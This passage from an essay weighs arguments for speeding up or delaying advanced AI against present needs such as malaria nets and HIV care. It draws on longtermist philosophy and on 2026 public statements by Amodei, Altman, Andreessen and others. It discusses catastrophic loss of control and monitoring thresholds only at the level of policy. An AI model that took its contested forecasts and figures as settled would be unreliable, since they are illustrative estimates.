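Barnett is right that the deaths are equally bad whatever people call them. But his gunman has no good reason to stop the operation, and people who favour delay think they have one. A closer comparison is a drug regulator that forbids the sale of a promising heart drug until trials are complete. Some patients die whom the drug would have saved. Few people accuse the regulator of killing them, because the drug might have killed more. The critic similarly argued that Barnett's cancer example assumes a cure with no serious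 danger to others. Barnett agreed that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

Suppose a government stops paying for HIV drugs and gives the money to an AI laboratory. Many patients who are already taking the drugs will die without them. On Barnett's test, the government harms these patients, and more directly than a pause harms people waiting for a cure nobody has found. The government probably harms them on the critic's test too, because it resembles the surgeon who walks out. A private donor who never supported the clinic and gives to AI instead is more like the scientist who retires.

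An advocate of speed can't consistently say that a pause kills people but that cutting off their medicine merely fails to help them. The distinction between harming and failing to help creates a strong objection to paying for AI by withdrawing care that people already depend on, though it doesn't rule out spending new money to speed AI up.

### Duties to people who need help now

Most people think parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and doctors more to their own patients. A health ministry has a similar duty to its citizens. Many people also think the worst off should have priority, although Bostrom uses that idea to argue for launching advanced AI sooner. If the future is large enough, it may outweigh all these duties.

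Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that very high stakes often outweigh ordinary moral considerations. In wartime, for instance, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. They argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are high, no serious prohibition applies and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They think the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

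*In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the principle "extremely modest". It adds that good people want to act well, not just do their duty, so they can have decisive reasons to choose the best option even when nobody would call it a duty.

Greaves and MacAskill keep the principle modest by allowing several exceptions. They accept that a parent may always be permitted to save her own child, and that torture may always be wrong. They deny that long-term benefits could justify atrocities such as the guillotine in the French Revolution, partly because there is nearly always another way to get a similar benefit. Their argument is clearest for someone choosing a career or deciding where to give a fixed charitable budget. They are less sure how much a whole society should give up.

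They also test the principle with examples such as a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. In a footnote, they concede that none of these examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. A minister who closes a hospital ward to fund a data centre passes up such a chance.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against an earlier version of the principle using a well-known thought experiment. A man called Jones is trapped under fallen equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think they should free him no matter how many viewers are watching. But if watching the match does each viewer a little good, the total benefit grows without limit as the number of viewers increases.

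Someone could answer that no amount of enjoyment from football could outweigh Jones's pain. Mogensen replies with a chain of comparisons. It would be better to spare a large number of people a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his, and better still to spare an even larger number a pain slightly milder than that. After enough steps, it would be better to spare a huge number of people the annoyance of missing a match than to spare Jones his pain. So leaving Jones there would produce the better outcome, yet the staff ought to free him. If that is right, high stakes don't always settle what people ought to do.

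Heikkinen finds a similar conflict between strong longtermism and views on which many small benefits cannot outweigh one large one, and traces it to the same principle.

The view that the staff must free Jones affects the comparison between AI and malaria nets. In the previous section, 8.2 billion people each reached a better life 1.2 hours sooner, for a combined gain about equal to that of 20,000 children who survived malaria. On this view, an hour or so per person can't outweigh a child's life. The 8,600 people whom faster AI would save from death still count in full, but the health programmes save more than twice as many.

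Greaves and MacAskill object that refusing to add up small benefits across many people goes too far. A soldier may have a duty to fight even though he improves each other citizen's prospects only very slightly. Mogensen also rejects an extreme version of this refusal, which would have people save one identified patient instead of vaccinating a population and saving millions. So a push for speed that prevented millions of deaths could still outweigh some present needs.

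Mogensen thinks a deeper problem for longtermism is that large choices change who will be born. He imagines a woman, Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Assuming for the sake of argument that blindness lowers a person's wellbeing, Mogensen says it would be better for her to wait, but he doubts that she has a duty to.

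He points out that she is morally allowed to have a blind child instead of no child, and to have no child instead of a sighted one. Anyone who says that she is not allowed to have the blind child instead of the sighted one needs to explain why. Mogensen adds that if she is allowed to make this choice once, she is presumably allowed to make it any number of times. The total loss of wellbeing could then be enormous, even though she would have done nothing wrong.

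If Mogensen is right, nobody has a duty to hurry AI for the sake of people in the year 3000, since a later arrival would change who is born and so make none of them worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would excuse governments from protecting future generations from climate change, because climate policy also affects who is born. They are right that this is hard to accept, so Mogensen's argument seriously challenges longtermism but does not refute it.

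The claim that getting advanced AI sooner matters more than present welfare fails for people with special duties to others. A doctor can't abandon her patients because an AI company needs staff, though she may change careers once someone else can look after them. For donors who are free to give anywhere, these duties only limit the claim. But the appeal to high stakes supports whatever is best for the far future, and on the earlier figures that is usually reducing risk rather than getting advanced AI sooner.

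### Tiny chances of vast value

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate fanaticism with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people, with nobody saved if the gamble fails. The second option saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the first. But anyone who chooses it will almost certainly save nobody, and the thousand people they could have saved will die.

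On the largest estimate in the earlier table, a Milky Way full of digital minds would contain 10³² lives a year. If spending $100 million on faster AI brought that future 1.2 hours sooner, it would add about 10²⁸ lives. A donor who gave that future only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance would still expect the spending to add over 100 million lives. That donor would fund faster AI and let 20,000 children die of malaria whom the same money could have saved, even though the donor thinks that future will almost certainly never exist.

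Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, but they tentatively keep expected value because the alternatives also have problems. They cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on a series of gambles that starts with a guaranteed benefit. Each later gamble offers a much larger prize with a slightly smaller chance of winning. If each step cuts the chance by 1%, it falls from certainty to one in a trillion in about 2,750 steps. Someone who accepts every step ends up with the one-in-a-trillion gamble, and the only way to avoid this is to reject, at some step, an arbitrarily larger prize because the chance of winning it is 1% smaller.

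Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the chances of preventing a catastrophe are not so tiny for a whole society. They think $1 billion of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, which guards against a risk of about one in a million. Individual gifts are harder to defend. If $10 billion cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, Greaves and MacAskill say a $10,000 gift would cut it by one in ten billion, though their own figures give one in a hundred billion.

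Very small probabilities can just as easily count against speed. A chance of about 1 in 70 million billion that rushing AI destroys the same Milky Way future would cancel the gain from those 1.2 hours, and nobody can rule out a risk that small. One critic of longtermism complains that people can fiddle with such numbers until they justify taking money from any charity. The same method could justify taking money from efforts to speed up AI.

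Fanaticism is therefore a good reason to reject a case for speed that depends on a remote chance of an enormous future, but not one that depends on, say, a 50% chance of curing people who are alive now.

### How long our influence lasts

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether our influence on the far future fades too quickly to outweigh the good we can do now. He compares spending $1 million on health programmes in poor countries, which he estimates would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on preventing human extinction.

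He assumes that the second option raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. This figure is deliberately low. He gets it by supposing that a thousand years of everyone's work could cut the risk by one percentage point, then calculating how much of that work $1 million would buy.

Later events can cancel the benefit. Humanity might survive the next thousand years and then destroy itself in a war. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. After either event, having spent the $1 million would make no further difference to the future.

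Suppose first that people never leave the Solar System and together live six billion healthy years annually. The $1 million then adds an expected 0.00012 healthy years for each year its effect lasts, so the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the health programmes.

A lasting effect is worth far more if people settle other stars, because the volume they reach grows with the cube of time. In Tarsney's main version of this model, they set out in a thousand years, expand at a tenth of the speed of light and average 300 million people per star. Preventing extinction then does more good than the health programmes if the chance of an event that cancels the effect is below about 0.0135% a year, or one every 7,400 years on average.

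Nobody knows how often such events would happen, so Tarsney also works out what follows from small chances of a long future. He assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to people settling the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance to cancelling events happening no more than once in a million years. Preventing extinction then has at least 47 times the expected value of the health programmes, but almost all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both conditions hold. Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for someone who always follows expected value. For anyone else, it may depend on a tolerance for fanaticism or on facts about the future that are plausible but not obvious.

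Tarsney's result doesn't support the case for speed. He sets speed-ups aside because they don't put the world in a lasting state it would otherwise have missed. If a donor brings advanced AI forward by 1.2 hours, the world would have had it 1.2 hours later anyway. Any lasting benefit has to come from having it earlier, which his model doesn't measure.

### Promised utopias and present harm

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence grew out of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They say companies harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while using talk of safety and benefits for humanity to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined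 tasks instead, because engineers can test those properly.

Torres has also argued in essays that a large enough imagined future can make any present suffering look trivial. Torres cites a 2002 paper in which Bostrom wrote that, for humankind as a whole, disasters such as the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres also cites a dissertation in which Beckstead suggests that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative.

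Longtermists can reply that most of them favour caution over speed. Bostrom puts safety first when he counts all future people. Greaves and MacAskill's main examples of ways to improve the far future are work on AI safety, pandemics and asteroids.

This reply is right about what most longtermists recommend, but it doesn't fully answer Gebru and Torres, who are also concerned with what the movement has helped to build. In 2017, for instance, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, hoping to influence its work on safety. Even a cautious longtermist may rank malaria nets below AI safety, the kind of ranking that troubles Torres.

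Barnett, who wants AI sooner, raises a similar objection against longtermists who would delay it. He argues that if more than 10²³ possible future people count in full, the billions alive today count for almost nothing, and he calls that stance ghastly. People who want AI faster and people who want it slower can both object to sacrificing the living for a vast future, so we can't tell from the objection alone which is better.

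Greaves and MacAskill imagine that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. They use the example to discuss how much people fail to foresee. It also shows how people who sincerely believe in a glorious future can excuse cruelty that achieves nothing.

A link to eugenics doesn't refute the argument for speed, because an idea with a bad history can still be true. But a company that asks poor families to give up health care now for abundance later may keep its profits even if the abundance never comes, while the families can't get back children who died without that care. That is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence from the company than its own forecasts.

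## How to read public arguments for speed or delay

Few people who argue publicly about the pace of AI give calculations, and even fewer state their moral view. Four questions help show what their arguments depend on.

1. Whose welfare counts? It could be that of people alive today, of everyone who will ever live, or of one country's citizens.
2. What is the writer comparing? Speed can compete with present welfare or with safety, and safety can compete with present welfare.
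3. Which of the six premises would an opponent deny, even after granting the rest?
4. Is the benefit total or marginal? The total is what advanced AI as a whole would bring. The marginal benefit is the difference made by one law, one donation or one month's delay.

The argument "AI will cure cancer, so we mustn't slow it down" is about living patients and compares speed with delay. An opponent could agree that AI will cure cancer and still deny premise 4, that haste adds little danger. The stated benefit is the total value of the cure, but a three-month delay would only postpone the cure by about three months.

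### Arguments for speed

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote one of the best-known defences of speed, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples include car crashes and pandemics, so he is talking about people who are alive now or soon will be.

Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable", which comes close to rejecting premise 5. He doesn't argue that people's present welfare should give way to speed, so anyone who cites him to justify moving money from clinics to data centres needs a further argument.

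Andreessen's case depends on premise 4. Even if advanced AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, a month's delay would lead to about five million deaths. If a month of testing lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1 in 1,600, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused. Andreessen may think testing would achieve much less than that, but that would be a reason to oppose useless delay rather than "any deceleration".

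Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, offers a different reason for speed. Its founders include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. They argue that life and intelligence naturally grow and capture more energy, that people should help this along, and that the intelligence need not be biological. Their argument doesn't rest on benefits to cancer patients, or even to human descendants. They also need a reason to think that whatever tends to grow is good. If the growth is as natural as they believe, one more engineer working to speed it up may make little difference.

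President Trump's case for speed is about national power. In September 2026 he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump puts American dominance over China ahead of regulation. Trump's argument is mainly about the welfare of Americans, and it compares speed with safety.

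The worry about China is reasonable, but we can't infer from the value of winning how much a two-month delay would affect the chance of winning. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

Other American officials disagree with Trump. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws call coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

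### Arguments for delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one, because if only one company stopped, the others could continue.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on counting future people. Suppose, for illustration, that a launch today would have a 99% chance of killing everyone. Even if success gave people Bostrom's 1,400 extra years, they would gain only 14 years on average, compared with the 40 they can expect without a launch. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore care about the same living people as Andreessen and reach the opposite conclusion. They disagree with him mostly about whether anyone can make the technology safe, so arguing about the value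 of future generations won't settle the dispute.

A broader group signed a 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gives the text and reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The second condition addresses the problem of consent, which most arguments for speed leave out.

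In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed within a day or so.

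The distinction matters because someone can want the ability to slow AI development without wanting to slow it now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories don't all agree. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the letter in a personal comment, describing a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and calling for coordination to slow it down.

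Dario Amodei signed the letter and then, in September, called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Amodei believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

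Amodei acknowledges that delay could harm living people, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The benefit he claims for delay is a reduction in risk, so we can test it with the earlier figures. About 1.5% of people alive today would die during a two-year delay. If AI would otherwise have a 20% chance of killing everyone, the delay would have to lower that chance to below about 18.8% to be worthwhile for living people. A large reduction in risk would easily meet that threshold.

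Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of stronger ones. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That is plausible given what companies learned from the incidents of 2026, but it doesn't show how much safer two years of study would make a superintelligence.

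He also sets a condition that makes the delay harder to achieve. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports limits on selling China advanced chips partly for this reason.

### What has changed since October 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but again argued for slowing down. He proposed federal legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier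 model to improve later ones.

The claim that Anthropic's six-week delay will cause seven million deaths, at 170,000 a day, is right only if the delay holds up advanced AI everywhere by six weeks and if that AI's arrival would have stopped all deaths. Other companies are still training models, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued, which will recover some of the lost time. For the same reasons, a delay at one company may do little for the world's safety.

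In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project says Amodei asks for too little. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

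Lifland and Amodei both weigh speed against safety, but they disagree about how quickly delay makes AI safer. If safety improves slowly, the choice between speed and safety also depends on whether future people count, because a small cut in risk justifies a long wait only if they do.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Companies would have to show that they can monitor their systems before going beyond a first threshold. Altman and Brockman don't give a number for that threshold, so we can't yet tell from their statement whether they want AI sooner or later than it would otherwise arrive. They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose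 control of the future to it, but they don't say how large a chance of losing control they would accept.

In November, the conservative site Townhall published *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a column that directly compares speed with present welfare. It argues that AI companies should stop racing towards self-improvement and start curing disease, and that each should devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. Training and serving do compete, because a chip that is training a new model can't run an existing one for a hospital at the same time. But the proposal wouldn't ensure that the hospital got the chip, because a company could meet the target by generating advertisements.

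The columnist also describes the July letter as urging the industry to "pace the frontier", but the letter asked for the ability to slow AI development, not for a slowdown.

Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and investors sold AI shares because they expected closer scrutiny and slower construction. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* quotes a banker who thinks data centres already under construction will keep AI improving through 2028 and that later projects are the ones at risk. If he is right, new limits on construction would do little to delay an intelligence explosion that would otherwise happen in the next two years.

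### How longtermists divide

People who agree that the far future matters most still disagree about speed. Some put preventing extinction and other existential catastrophes first. Bostrom does this in his 2003 paper, and the main examples that Greaves and MacAskill give reflect the same priority. Lifland and colleagues also focus their pacing proposals on existential risk. On this view, delaying AI is worthwhile if it makes survival even slightly more likely, and speeding it up is worthwhile only if that does the same. Malaria nets usually rank below safety work on this view, but that is no reason to rank them below faster AI.

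A second group worries more about what humanity will do with the future if it survives. In the *Better Futures* essays (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that humanity could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved, for instance by settling on bad values or letting a few people take permanent control.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be (both figures are invented). The expected value is then 8% of the best possible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 80%. This calculation doesn't account for how hard either improvement would be to achieve.

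For this second group, speed matters mainly because it affects who controls advanced AI and how much time people have to decide what to do with it. In a billion-year future, raising the future's quality from 10% to 10.1% of the best possible would justify about ten million years of delay. The same view could favour one country moving fast if that kept a dictatorship from getting advanced AI first, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. Helping people now would rank high if it made societies fairer or more democratic in lasting ways, and otherwise below work on laws and institutions.

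A smaller group favours faster progress. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that future benefits deserve nearly as much weight as present ones, and that sustainable economic growth is therefore among the most important goals because it compounds over generations. He supports redistribution to the poor mainly to the extent that it helps growth, so he comes closer than the other two groups to putting progress ahead of present welfare.

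But Cowen means growth that lasts, and a technology that might kill everyone threatens it. His argument is also weaker over millions of years, because growth has to level off, as Christiano and Ord point out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives longtermists a better reason for speed, which is to get through a dangerous period sooner, though this only works if AI doesn't bring more danger than it removes.

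### Errors to look for

**Some arguments switch between present and future people.** Andreessen points to people who will die without AI. Later in the manifesto he imagines a population of 50 billion or more and life "in the stars". He doesn't combine the two, but a reader easily could, taking the urgency from the people who will die and the enormous stakes from the 50 billion.

The combination doesn't work, because a year's delay weighs heavily only in a calculation that leaves out the 50 billion. The same people have to count in both the benefits and the dangers of speed.

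Some public arguments count AI's benefits from the day it arrives. The Townhall columnist thinks AI could cure cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029, and calls this "very doable". That date was 26 months away at the time of writing, far less than an ordinary drug spends in trials.

The columnist makes the opposite mistake by asking which diseases AI has cured since Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024. Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years starts when powerful AI arrives, so it hasn't failed yet. But Amodei made this mistake easier to make when he wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which counts from 2026 whether or not powerful AI exists yet.

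**Some arguments treat speed as free of risk.** Andreessen counts the people who would die because of a delay, but not those who might die without one. He says he believes in "not Apocalypse", but a statement of faith can't replace an estimate. Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, which similarly leaves out the case in which the winning country can't control what it has built.

**Some arguments for delay treat the present as free of risk.** The state lawmakers want companies to "eliminate the risk" of catastrophe, and the 2025 statement would keep superintelligence banned until experts agree that it is safe. Neither demand limits the wait. If it lasted 50 years, more than half of the people now alive would die in the meantime. By the earlier estimate based on Ord's figures, a war, a pandemic or something else would also have about a 3% chance of ending humanity's prospects in that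 time.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept those losses because they think the alternative is almost certain death. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% can't adopt their conclusion without explaining why such a long wait is still worthwhile.

**High stakes don't prove that one's own action matters.** The Townhall columnist's confidence about cancer rests partly on AI developers' promise of $2.4 billion in computing power for the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme. Cancer kills millions of people a year, but that doesn't show what this computing power would achieve. The sum is about a third of 1% of what the four largest investors planned to spend in 2026. The computing power could do a lot of good if cancer researchers are short of it, but less if they are waiting for trial results.

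People who work on safety can make the same mistake. Amodei at least makes the right kind of claim when he says Anthropic could make the risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. His evidence is that other companies copy practices that help Anthropic recruit. thezvi replies that having Anthropic among the leading companies also pushes the others to race. Both effects could be real, and we can't infer which is larger from the importance of preventing a catastrophe.
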